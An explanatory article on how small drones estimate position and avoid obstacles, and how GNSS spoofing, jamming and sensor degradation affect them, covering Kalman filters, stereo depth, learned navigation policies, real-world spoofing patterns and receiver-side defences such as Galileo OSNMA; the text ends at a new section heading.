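# How small drones lose and keep safe flight when their sensors are spoofed, blinded or overloaded

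## How a small drone finds its position and avoids obstacles

A small drone is an unmanned aircraft whose size, weight and power limit the sensors and computer it can carry. US rules define small unmanned aircraft as those weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). Operators use them to deliver medical supplies, inspect industrial sites and search for missing people. Unless a pilot is steering continuously, onboard software has to work out where the drone is and keep it clear of trees, walls and wires. These two tasks usually require different hardware.

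A small drone gets its position mostly from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo. A receiver on the drone computes position, velocity and time from the satellites' signals. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, stay inside a permitted area and return home.

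Small drones avoid obstacles mostly with cameras, and increasingly with neural networks that interpret the images. Skydio, an American manufacturer, launched an early consumer drone of this kind at the end of 2019, a $999 video drone with six navigation cameras. In *Tackling Extreme Visual Conditions for Autonomous UAVs In the Wild* (2020), Skydio's head of autonomy, Martiros, described the company's work on estimating motion and depth from those cameras.

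### From the sensors to an estimate of position

When a drone flying between trees at 12 m/s (43 km/h) captures a camera frame showing a trunk ahead, its software needs an estimate of the drone's own motion before it can use the frame to steer.

The drone's fastest source of position data is the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a set of accelerometers and gyroscopes. Software adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. Small errors accumulate in this calculation and become too large after only a few seconds, according to *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a manual page for the open-source autopilot ArduPilot. GNSS is slower and noisier from one reading to the next, but it does not drift. The documentation for PX4, another open-source autopilot, lists 0.8 m as the typical horizontal error of a standard receiver with 14 satellites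 in use. By default, PX4 accepts GNSS data only after the receiver has met several quality limits for ten seconds, including an estimated error under 3 m and at least six satellites. A barometer provides height and a magnetometer provides heading.

Cameras can also measure the aircraft's own motion. In visual-inertial odometry, software tracks corners and other distinctive points from frame to frame and combines their apparent movement with IMU data to estimate the aircraft's movement without satellite signals.

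Some drones also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar is accurate, but *Stereo-Planner* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that its moving parts are vulnerable in crashes and that mainstream drones from DJI, Skydio and Autel more often use pairs of cameras. According to *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), radar's main advantage for small quadrotors (drones with four rotors) is that it keeps its range in poor visibility. Either sensor can take over as a fallback when the software classifies the main sensor as unreliable.

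These parts run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures per second for a quadrotor: up to 1,000 IMU readings, 200 flight controller updates, 30 camera frames, 10 new plans and 2 updates of the three-dimensional map. Each module uses the newest data available. At 12 m/s, the drone travels 40 cm between camera frames and 6 m between map updates.

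The state estimator merges the motion sensors into one estimate of position, velocity and attitude, meaning the angles at which the aircraft tilts and points. It is usually a Kalman filter, which repeats two steps. It first predicts the new state from the old one. When a sensor reading arrives, it compares the reading with the prediction and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. Engineers call that difference the innovation:

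y = z − Hx

Here x is the predicted state, Hx is the reading the sensor should give if the prediction is right, z is the actual reading, and y is the innovation.

*A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) describes a robot that moves along a line at about 4 m/s and measures its position every half second. If it starts at zero, the filter predicts 2.0 m for the first measurement. The sensor reports 1.8 m, so the difference, called the innovation, is −0.2 m. The filter then moves its estimate toward the measurement by an amount that depends on the assumed uncertainty of the prediction and the measurement. If both are equally uncertain, it moves the estimate halfway, to 1.9 m. It also lowers its speed estimate, although no sensor measured speed, because a robot that falls short of its predicted position was probably moving more slowly than assumed.

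According to ArduPilot, a drone also uses its GNSS position to correct its estimates of velocity, attitude and gyroscope error. A false position can therefore cause errors in quantities that the receiver never reported.

PX4 uses the IMU only for prediction and corrects the estimate with GNSS, barometer, magnetometer and vision data. Because these readings arrive with different delays, PX4 stores them, runs the filter on data from slightly in the past, and uses recent IMU data to bring the estimate up to the present.

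A large innovation, the difference between a sensor's reading and the filter's prediction, is a warning sign. ArduPilot's page describes an older filter, since replaced by successors built on it, in which the user sets a limit called a gate and the filter rejects any reading whose innovation exceeds it. A gate of 3 means three times the standard deviation that the filter assumes. A reading that is wrong by less than that gets through. By default, PX4 uses a single filter that receives data from sensors already selected for it. PX4's developers write that this arrangement protects against loss of data, but not against a sensor whose errors are too large for the filter and controllers to compensate.

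### From two images to a distance

The camera frame still has to yield the distance to the trunk. One image gives the direction of an object and, by itself, no reliable scale. Two cameras side by side supply the scale, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. The formula for stereo depth is short:

z = f·b/d

In this formula, z is the distance to the object (not a general sensor reading, as above), f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras, and d is the disparity, which is the shift in pixels between the two images.

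With a focal length of 400 pixels and cameras 10 cm apart, f·b is 40 pixel-metres, so a trunk 10 m away shifts by 4 pixels between the two images. The software that matches the images might get that shift wrong by half a pixel.

| True distance | Correct shift | Distance if the shift is half a pixel too small | Distance if it is half a pixel too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 8 pixels | 5.3 m | 4.7 m |
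| 10 m | 4 pixels | 11.4 m | 8.9 m |
| 20 m | 2 pixels | 26.7 m | 16.0 m |

The same small error in the measured shift changes the distance estimate by about 30 cm at 5 m and by several metres at 20 m. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, give the approximate rule Δz = z²·Δd/(f·b), in which the error grows with the square of the distance. This rule gives the same distance error whether the measured shift is too large or too small. The exact version in *When 3DGS Meets Narrow Baselines* (2026) gives a larger error when the shift is too small, as the table shows. That error is also the dangerous one, because it makes the trunk look farther away than it is.

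Small drones have no room to overcome this limit by mounting their cameras farther apart. *Collaborative drones for long-range perception* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, puts the practical limit for cameras 10 cm apart at roughly 20 m. Researchers there and in Shanghai reached 70 m by placing the cameras on two drones that fly about 3 m apart.

Stereo also depends on finding the same detail in both images, and thin branches may be missing from the depth map entirely. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a neural network that cleans up noisy depth maps and fills partial gaps, but the network could not restore a branch that was entirely missing. Glare can remove detail in a similar way.

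### Two designs of learned obstacle avoidance

Conventional software turns depth readings into a map of free and occupied space, searches the map for a clear path, and sends it to a controller. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors and delays build up over these stages, so that the process tends to fail at high speed on a small computer. Learned obstacle avoidance replaces some or all of this process with a neural network, which may estimate depth, choose the movement, or both.

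In the more cautious design, the network only estimates depth and a conventional planner chooses the path. *Zero-Shot Metric Depth Estimation via Monocular Visual-Inertial Rescaling for Autonomous Aerial Navigation* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone of this kind, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that uses a single forward camera for depth. Its network, the small version of Depth Anything V2, estimates which objects are nearer but does not output reliable distances in metres. Visual-inertial odometry supplies those distances for a sparse set of points. The software fits a curve to these points and uses it to convert the whole image to metres, at 15 frames a second. A planner that runs 12 times a second then selects among short manoeuvres.

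The aircraft completed two flights in a dusty tunnel, each to a target 7 m away behind concrete pillars. This was a small test, and the simulations give a better idea of the accuracy. In a simulated mine and sewer, the estimated depths were off by about 13% on average. In an outdoor scene with trees and open sky, the average error was 26%, and only 61% of the estimates were within 25% of the true depth. Yang and colleagues expect problems wherever sky fills much of the image, because sky has no points that can be used to set the scale.

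In the bolder design the network outputs the movement itself. An early landmark was *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), whose network learned by imitating an expert planner that had full knowledge of the simulated surroundings; it reached 10 m/s outdoors. Current systems differ in how much they leave to the software below them:

- *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a network that outputs velocity commands, which a commercial DJI M300 accepts through its standard interface. The field trials covered 650 m.
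- The network of Li and colleagues goes further down and outputs thrust and rotation rates, with no map and no planner. It flew at up to 7.5 m/s outdoors.
- Shen and colleagues' network turns a pair of colour images into a short trajectory without producing a depth map on the way. A 420 g drone with this network reached 7.9 m/s in a vehicle loading bay that it had never flown in.

Shen and colleagues also compared the two designs in simulation. Their network took 19.5 ms per decision. A large depth network followed by a conventional planner took 82 ms, and its success rate in a simulated forest was lower by 21% to 46%, depending on flight speed. The time difference is partly due to the size of the depth network. A smaller one would have been quicker, but its distance estimates were so inaccurate that the planner did badly even at 4 m/s. The conventional map adds further delay because a spot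 is marked as occupied only after several sightings.

A network that goes straight from images to a trajectory is faster but harder to check. It produces no intermediate depth map that other software could compare with a radar or lidar reading, so a check has to look at the network's inputs or at the movement it proposes. Many of these networks, including Li and colleagues', take a depth image as input and inherit its errors. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Learning Visual Navigation for Drones in Cluttered Environments*, Yu (2026) treats the gap between ideal depth in the simulator and noisy stereo depth in the real world as a main obstacle to using such networks outside the laboratory.

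Obstacle avoidance still fails in some tests. Shen and colleagues report 95% success at 8 m/s in simulation, or one failure in twenty runs. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a real flight of more than 35 m at an average of 7 m/s, but only 64% success in 100 simulated runs among dense moving obstacles, which its training had not included. In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) attribute most collisions in tight spaces to the aircraft moving sideways or in another direction its camera does not cover. They trained their network to keep the aircraft facing its direction of travel and to slow it down near obstacles.

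Whichever design produces the movement command, a flight controller turns it into motor power. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show this as a series of nested loops. The controller uses the error in position to set a desired velocity, the error in velocity to set a desired attitude, and the error in attitude to set a desired rotation rate. The last loop uses the error in rotation rate to work out what the motors must do. All these errors are calculated from the state estimator's output, so if the position estimate is wrong, the controller will smoothly steer the aircraft away from its intended position.

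### The distance needed to stop

Between the trunk's appearance in the frame and the first braking force, time passes. This latency runs from the moment the sensor captures the scene to the moment the aircraft acts on it. The distance needed to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where d now stands for distance, v is the speed, t the latency and a the braking deceleration. At 12 m/s, with a latency of 0.15 s and braking at 6 m/s², the drone travels 1.8 m before it begins to slow and another 12 m while braking, 13.8 m in all.

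*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) requires the longest stopping distance, including the distance flown during the latency, to be shorter than the distance at which the sensors always detect an obstacle. If an overloaded computer increases the latency from 0.15 s to 0.5 s, the example drone needs 18 m to stop, close to the limit that MBZUAI gives for a small stereo pair.

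Depth errors reduce the same margin. Suppose the drone starts to react when its cameras place the trunk at 13.8 m, but the measured shift between the images is half a pixel too small. With the cameras from the earlier example, the trunk is really 11.8 m away, and the drone would hit it at about 5 m/s.

A drone could also dodge the obstacle, which requires a different calculation. In the radar study, the highest safe closing speed is the detection range divided by the sum of latency and evasion time. If the obstacle is approaching, its own speed counts toward that limit. Dodging can take less room than stopping, but only if the space to the side is free and the sensors cover it.

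### Failures, and how to score an alarm

Jamming and spoofing are among the faults that can disrupt this chain. Jamming covers a signal with noise, so the receiver reports either nothing or poor signal quality. Spoofing sends false signals that a sensor processes as real, so the sensor reports a wrong value with normal confidence. According to Sharifi and colleagues, civil GPS signals are open to manipulation partly because they are unencrypted. PX4's quality limits for GNSS defend well against a weak signal, but a convincing false one may meet them all.

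Sensors can also degrade naturally, without an attacker. Buildings block satellite signals, and Martiros lists glare, fog, rain, dirty lenses, motion blur and blank walls among the conditions in which cameras fail. Strong light can cause sensor saturation, in which a camera receives too much light to distinguish brightness levels.

A lost link is the loss of the radio connection that a pilot or ground system uses to control and monitor the aircraft. It usually triggers a failsafe, a preprogrammed response such as hovering, returning home or landing. Losing the link does not by itself harm the drone's sensors.

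Engineers add spare sensors to guard against all of these problems, but the spares help only if they fail separately. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent sensors or checks at once. A broadband jammer, for example, can block both the control link and GNSS, leaving the drone without the position it needs to return home. Shared hardware is a less obvious common cause. On Shen and colleagues' drone, the state estimator and the obstacle-avoiding network use the same pair of cameras, so low sun could affect both together. On the Carnegie Mellon drone, every program shared one computer, and the depth network slowed from about 20 frames a second in bench tests to 15 in flight.

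To catch such faults, designers add a runtime monitor, software that checks sensors, networks or behaviour in flight and raises an alarm when they look unreliable. Most monitors score how suspicious the current data are and compare the score with a threshold. A monitor can err by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by failing to raise one during a fault (a miss). The Kalman filter's gate shows the trade-off between these errors, because a tighter gate rejects more good readings, as ArduPilot notes, and a looser one accepts more bad ones.

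A monitor that checks 30 frames a second and wrongly flags only 1% of the good ones raises 18 false alarms a minute. Designers can require ten suspicious frames in a row before the alarm sounds. This removes most false alarms but adds a third of a second of delay, during which a drone flying at 12 m/s travels 4 m.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. For example, three normal frames might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two frames with glare 0.3 and 0.8. The glare frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one glare frame and one normal frame, so the AUROC is 0.83.

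The AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it does not depend on any one threshold. For the same reason, it does not give the number of false alarms a pilot would face. It also does not measure delay. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 that takes one second to respond would let the example drone fly 12 m before it began to brake.

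## What false satellite signals do to the aircraft

The effect of spoofing on a drone depends on how the false position moves and on which of the drone's functions rely on it.

### Why civil signals can be imitated

A GNSS satellite transmits a radio wave that carries a fast, repeating code and a slower stream of data about the satellite's orbit and clock. The receiver knows the code in advance. It shifts its own copy in time until the copy matches the incoming signal, and the size of the shift gives the signal's travel time and therefore the distance to the satellite. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, write the measured distance to satellite i as

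ρᵢ = ‖p − sᵢ‖ + b + εᵢ

Here p is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the position of satellite i, b is the clock error expressed in metres, and εᵢ is noise. There are four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so the receiver needs at least four satellites. It starts from a guess and adjusts the position and clock error until the calculated distances match the measured ones as closely as possible. The remaining differences are called residuals.

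With more than four satellites, the receiver can use the residuals to check the distances. This can reveal one false distance among eight genuine ones, because it fits badly, but it misses eight false distances that all fit the same false point, because their residuals are as small as those of genuine signals. If every signal is delayed equally, the position stays right but the time is wrong. An extra microsecond adds 300 m to every distance, and the receiver treats all of it as clock error.

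Civil satellite signals can be imitated because their structure is public and they are extremely weak when they arrive. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* that, because the structure is public, a receiver has difficulty telling a genuine signal from a false one in the same format. After travelling more than 20,000 km, the genuine signal can reach the antenna with as little as −160 dBW (a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt), which is far below the receiver's own thermal noise.

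Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2003, when Warner and Johnston described a simple demonstration of GPS spoofing. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin captured a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. They made its receiver indicate that the hovering aircraft was climbing, so the autopilot descended. In 2019 Noh and colleagues published a method for hijacking consumer drones and leading them away safely. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) write in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* that most earlier work dealt with autopilots on simple missions, such as flying to a set point.

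### A jump, a false track or a slow drift

In the simplest kind of spoofing, every affected receiver reports the same fixed position, often an airport. The sender does not need to know anything about a particular aircraft. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes airliners over the eastern Mediterranean that appeared to be at Beirut or Cairo airport. The reported position jumps, often by many kilometres, and the reported speed drops to zero. If a hovering drone's state estimator accepted such a jump, the controller would calculate a position error of several kilometres and fly the drone to correct it. Because the reported position would never change, the error would not shrink and the drone would keep going.

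To create a moving false track, a spoofer must transmit signals for a position that changes over time, but it can still send the same track to every receiver in range. The receiver then reports a false velocity as well as a false position, which looks more like real flight. If a spoofer simulated a circle 400 m across at 70 km/h, the receiver on a hovering drone would report one lap about every 65 seconds. The drone's controller would try to counteract this false movement.

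A slow drift starts from the drone's true position and gradually moves the reported position away from it, so there is no jump to notice. The sender must track the drone by radar or by sight throughout the attack, which Jung and colleagues call a fundamental limitation in practice. A drift is the hardest of these cases for the drone's software to recognise because the receiver still reports the drone's real movements, with a small error added. The controls appear to work normally, but if the reported position slides 10 m east, the controller moves the drone 10 m west to bring the reported position back onto the planned line.

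According to the avionics manufacturer Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a spoofer that captures only some of a receiver's signals has much the same effect as jamming, whereas full capture without detection gives misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. Some aircraft near Kaliningrad experience both. Lo and colleagues followed a business jet that lost its position, then reported a false one in Kaliningrad, lost that too and finally recovered the true one. A receiver that loses its position and regains it somewhere implausible is therefore suspect, even if its signal quality looks good again.

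### The patterns now seen worldwide

Most of the evidence on real spoofing comes from airliners. They broadcast their GNSS position about twice a second through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast), and anyone with a suitable radio can receive it. Lo and colleagues, at Stanford University, look for spoofing by searching these broadcasts for jumps in position that no airliner could fly. Spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month in the summer of 2024, according to *GPS Spoofing* (2024), a report by OPSGROUP, an association of flight-operations staff.

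Spoofing once usually placed the aircraft at a false fixed point, but false positions that move along a track have become common. In April 2026, Romano, Lo and colleagues reported in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft* that circles of various sizes and speeds are now the most common pattern. They found that the number of spoofing events kept rising through 2025, while the share of flight time affected fell from 2024 to 2025, perhaps because spoofing decreased in Israel.

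The size and speed of the false tracks differ by region. The table gives the figures that Lo and colleagues found in March 2025.

| Region | Width of the track | Speed along it | Likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2 to 11 km | about 200 km/h near Smolensk | Cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones |
| India–Pakistan border | 300 to 380 m | about 110 km/h | Small military drones |
| Myanmar | 60 to 400 m | about 70 km/h on the widest circle | Small commercial drones |

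The last column is an inference, based on Lo and colleagues' reasoning that a false track resembles the flight of the aircraft it is meant to affect. The Smolensk circle, for example, moves at nearly the cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone (185 km/h), far slower than an airliner. The same researchers add that forces opposed to the junta in Myanmar tend to fly small commercial drones. There is no comparable record for small drones because, as Sharifi and colleagues note, regulators generally discourage or prohibit them from using ADS-B. The data therefore show where false signals reach airliners at high altitude, but not how many drones they have brought down.

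These signals also affect people not involved in the conflict. The spoofing in Myanmar continued during and after the earthquake of 28 March 2025, when international rescue teams needed satellite positioning.

### Geofences, stored obstacles and cameras

A geofence is a boundary in software that keeps a drone out of a forbidden area or inside a permitted one. A false position can trigger the geofence when the drone is far from the real boundary. Romano and colleagues think spoofers who make receivers report a false position at an airport are probably trying to make consumer drones land, because the software of many such drones has treated airports as forbidden areas.

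That effect has weakened on drones from DJI, the largest manufacturer. DJI began replacing its no-fly zones with warnings in parts of Europe in January 2024 and in the United States in January 2025 (DJI, 2025). It extended the change to its remaining markets from 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). An updated drone that false signals place at an airport should now warn its pilot instead of refusing to take off. Drones without the update may still react the old way, as may drones from other makers and drones with a fence that the operator has set for a particular job.

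A geofence can also fail to respond when a drone leaves the permitted area if false signals keep its reported position inside. A drone that relies on a false position to fly home may likewise arrive somewhere else.

Stored obstacles create a more immediate danger. Suppose a map contains a radio mast, and the planned route passes 5 m to the left of it. If the reported position is 5 m to the left of the true one, the controller moves the drone 5 m to the right, straight into the mast. The software calculates the direction and distance to a stored obstacle as

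r = o − p

where o is the obstacle's position and p the drone's. A false offset e in the drone's position changes the result to r − e, so the whole error goes into the calculated clearance. Airliners have a similar problem. OPSGROUP lists the ground-proximity warning system among the equipment that spoofing disrupts, and this system compares the aircraft's position with stored terrain.

A stereo camera measures the mast's position relative to the drone without using satellite signals. A mast 10 m ahead therefore still appears 10 m ahead, even if the satellite receiver gives a position in another country. This makes avoidance that uses only the current images much less exposed to spoofing than avoidance that relies on a map.

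Camera-based obstacle avoidance is not completely independent of GNSS. Many drones combine successive depth images into a map, using the state estimator's position to place each image. If false signals make that position drift by 1 m every second, a tree that left the camera's view five seconds ago is 5 m out of place on the map. The direction to the destination also usually comes from GNSS, so the drone can avoid each obstacle while flying to the wrong place.

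When drones use broadcast positions to avoid each other, an error in either drone's satellite receiver can affect the result, because each drone reports the position its own receiver calculates. If false signals affect only one of two drones, the calculated distance between them contains the full error. If a fixed-position spoofer affects both, they report the same point, and the software calculates a separation of zero however far apart they are. The drones may then make an abrupt and unnecessary manoeuvre. Small drones in the United States must also broadcast their position under the Remote ID rules, so false positions can reach traffic-management services and the authorities.

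Time errors are less visible. OPSGROUP reports that false signals have disrupted aircraft clocks along with many other systems. If a small drone sets its clock by GNSS, false signals can put the wrong time on its broadcasts and flight log, which makes an incident harder to reconstruct.

### Why false heading is especially dangerous

Romano and colleagues simulated the effects of false tracks on an existing F-16 model that can follow waypoints by itself. They varied which information came from GNSS. In some runs only the horizontal position was false, and in others some combination of velocity, altitude and heading was false too. When the simulated aircraft crossed a set line, the selected values switched from fully genuine to fully false.

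The researchers then varied the false track, using circles, polygons with 3 to 12 sides, figures of eight and landing approaches. The circles ranged in radius from 300 m to 9 km and in speed from 330 to 1,210 km/h. False tracks in real attacks are mostly slower and smaller, but the researchers scaled them up because an F-16 cruises at about 930 km/h and stalls at about 360 km/h.

In the circle and polygon tests, aircraft crashed only when their heading was derived from GNSS. False position and velocity could still send an aircraft with a true, independent heading the wrong way. Most crashes with circular tracks were stalls. The location of the false circle affected only how soon the aircraft crashed. With the same false data and the same circle (1.5 km radius, flown at about 550 km/h), the time to crash ranged from 56 to 207 seconds. Slow false tracks tended to crash the aircraft sooner because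 the autopilot tried to correct a speed that appeared too low.

The simulation was deliberately simple. The F-16 represents any aircraft spoofers might target, its sensors have no errors, and no software combines GNSS with other sensors or checks them against each other. A real state estimator might have rejected some of the false data. A small quadrotor also has no wings to stall, so neither the crash times nor the stalls apply to it.

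The importance of heading does carry over, because a quadrotor corrects its position by tilting toward the target and needs its heading to determine which way to tilt. If the heading is wrong by an angle ψ, only a fraction cos ψ of the push goes toward the target. That fraction is 87% at an error of 30° and zero at 90°, and beyond 90° the correction pushes the drone away. When software takes the heading from the direction of reported movement, false positions that trace a circle make the estimated heading rotate continuously, regardless of where the nose points.

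Most small drones get their heading from a magnetometer, which GNSS spoofing does not affect. Some industrial drones calculate it from two GNSS antennas, which is more precise, as Zeng and colleagues explain. An assessor should therefore find out where the heading comes from and whether the aircraft switches to another source when GNSS becomes doubtful. There is also reason to look beyond the magnetometer, because ArduPilot uses GNSS to correct attitude and gyroscope estimates, as described earlier.

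### Learned navigation on a false position

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. Researchers call the trained network a policy. If the policy's inputs include the drone's position, spoofing can make it output a movement that suits the false position instead of the real one.

Jung and colleagues tested a policy that receives a depth image and the distance and direction to its destination. It outputs a speed and a change of heading ten times a second. The network uses several layers to reduce the image to a smaller set of features before it adds the distance and direction. Jung and colleagues argue that these few numbers have a large influence on the drone's movement because they enter so late. An attacker can also falsify them more easily than the image, which would require precise changes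 to many pixels.

The researchers first tested how fast a false position could drift without PX4 rejecting it. In a simulation, they shifted PX4's estimate by about 0.1 m every 0.1 s, or 1 m/s, without exceeding the limit of the autopilot's innovation check. Each shift is well within normal GNSS error, but the shifts add up to 30 m in half a minute.

They then applied the same rate of drift to the policy in a second simulator, with an obstacle 100 m ahead of the drone and the destination 150 m ahead. The drone flew around the obstacle when the policy received the true position, but hit it when the position drifted, even though the depth camera was working normally. The drifting position also caused a collision when the destination lay 30 m to the side.

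This is good evidence that a working camera does not protect a policy that mixes images with position in one network. It is weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, because Jung and colleagues show individual flight paths and give no success rate. They also tested the autopilot and the policy separately, so no single simulation contained the whole chain from receiver to collision.

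A drone should be harder to mislead if separate modules handle navigation and obstacle avoidance. One module can set a direction toward the destination, and another, which receives no GNSS data, can block any movement into an obstacle that the cameras detect. The Carnegie Mellon drone's depth network and planner are closer to this arrangement, since its depth scale comes from visual-inertial odometry.

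#### Detecting the attack from the policy's own forecasts

Panda and Guo tried to detect a slow drift without examining the satellite signals. Their policy guides a simulated drone around a moving obstacle. It trains with a second network, the critic, which estimates the total future reward from the current situation. On a normal flight, the critic's estimates rise toward zero as the drone nears its destination. After the drift began, the estimates stayed low because the drone no longer appeared to make progress.

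The detector uses a statistical method to continuously estimate how long ago the pattern in the values last changed. It raises an alarm if the change appears recent. Its accuracy was close to perfect in 20 test flights. A neural network trained on normal flights gave more false alarms, and two simpler methods often missed the attack.

Twenty simulated flights are too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate. The false signals were designed to match genuine ones in strength, phase and delay, so the comparison with signal-based methods was bound to favour the new detector. The critic also receives the same false position as the policy, so its forecasts might not fall if a false track happened to resemble good progress.

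#### Training a policy to withstand false positions

Another approach is to train the policy to keep working when the drone's position estimate is wrong. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) start with a policy that has already learned to cope with disturbed actions. They then train it on observations altered in the ways that harm it most, and gradually make the alterations stronger.

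At each stage, the training tries to keep the critic's errors similar to those of the stage before. After every step, the critic's error is

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the future reward that the critic predicted for the old situation s and action a. The reward received is r, and Q(s′, a′) is the prediction for the new situation s′ and action a′. The factor γ slightly reduces that prediction. Training sorts the errors of the current critic and those of the previous one, averages the differences between values of the same rank, and adjusts the critic to make that average smaller. This is meant to keep the policy from losing what it learned earlier as the disturbances grow.

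The policy's training never included simulated GNSS spoofing, but in tests with a constant false offset it completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best competing robust policy. A policy with no robust training did better than several of the robust ones, which suggests that preparing for one kind of disturbance can be useless, or even harmful, against another.

In a second test, the false position made nearby obstacles appear farther away than they were. The drone still reached its destination under most policies, so Panda and colleagues compared the number of steps it took. At the median, the new policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust competitor.

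These figures count a mission as a success if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, even if it came too close to an obstacle on the way, so they do not measure safety. The drone took the obstacles' positions from ADS-B broadcasts and its own from GNSS, with no camera to check them. All the tests were simulated. Training can make a policy less sensitive to a false position, but it does not give the drone its true one, so a clearance the drone calculates as 8 m may be much smaller.

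### Defences inside the receiver

A receiver can look for false signals before it passes a position to the state estimator. The simplest check uses total signal power. Genuine satellite signals lie below the noise, so they add almost nothing to the power at the antenna. Another transmitter raises that power, and the receiver's automatic gain control reduces its amplification in response. Spanghero, Geib and colleagues (2025), in *GNSS jammer localization and identification with airborne commercial GNSS receivers*, point out that spoofers generally use much less power than jammers but still more than the satellites, so there is still a rise in power to detect. However, reflections and surroundings also affect the gain, for example at the entrance to a tunnel, and its normal range differs between receivers. A change in gain therefore justifies further checks but cannot prove an attack by itself.

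Receivers also report the strength of each satellite's signal relative to the noise. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, so tilting the antenna should strengthen some signals and weaken others. False signals from one transmitter all arrive from the same direction, so they should change together. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (Li, Villa and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof of concept based on these changes, using a commercial receiver and a satellite simulator. The researchers held the antenna still in each position, which made the signals easier to interpret than they would be on a drone that tilts constantly in flight.

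A receiver that uses several satellite systems can compare their positions. If someone imitates only GPS, the GPS position will disagree with the one from Galileo. The extra systems help less when interference covers all of them. At a monitoring station in Gdynia, Poland, about 90 km from Kaliningrad, Lo and colleagues recorded interference on two frequency bands that affected GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS together. They found no false positions at this station, so it was probably receiving only jamming. But jamming can still make spoofing harder to detect, because a receiver that loses three of the systems cannot check the fourth against another.

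Two antennas on the same aircraft provide a stronger test. With genuine signals, the two calculated positions differ by the distance between the antennas, whereas signals from a single false source tend to produce nearly the same position at both. Several coordinated transmitters could weaken this test, but size is the more common obstacle on a small drone. If the antennas are 30 cm apart, the distance between them is smaller than the typical 0.8 m error of a standard receiver, so a reliable comparison needs finer measurements of the radio wave itself. Larger antenna arrays can suppress signals from a suspicious direction, but Zeng and colleagues count them among the defences that small aircraft struggle to carry.

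If the same pair of antennas also supplies the drone's heading, the software should reject the GNSS heading as well as the position when it detects an attack. Otherwise the drone keeps using the heading input that caused the crashes in the Stanford simulation.

#### What signal authentication verifies

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) addresses the problem more directly by adding a digital signature to the data its satellites broadcast. A compatible receiver uses published keys to confirm that the data came from Galileo unaltered. The service has been operational since 24 July 2025. Many receivers need only a software change to support it, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*.

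So far, OSNMA has been adopted mainly outside aviation. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU that needs a tachograph, the device that records driving time, must have one with OSNMA. Timing receivers also use the service, and one manufacturer has built it into a chip for wearables and asset trackers. *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) lists drone navigation as an emerging use. An assessor cannot assume that a drone with a Galileo receiver has OSNMA.

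The OSNMA signature authenticates the navigation data but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. A delayed copy of a genuine signal still carries valid data, so it can pass the check and give a false distance. OSNMA currently covers only Galileo, although the operator plans to add authentication for GPS data. It does not protect against jamming. When OSNMA exposes false data, the receiver can reject them, but the drone then needs another source of position.

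A second service, the Galileo Signal Authentication Service, is meant to close the timing gap by authenticating the ranging signal itself. It uses an encrypted signal on another frequency, which the receiver must be able to pick up. Internal tests began on 3 December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) set out a plan to encrypt this signal across the whole constellation within 2026. In the published design, a receiver can authenticate the signal once every 30 seconds and gets the result at least a few seconds later. A drone at 12 m/s flies 360 m between checks.

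## Setting up checks that compare sensors with one another

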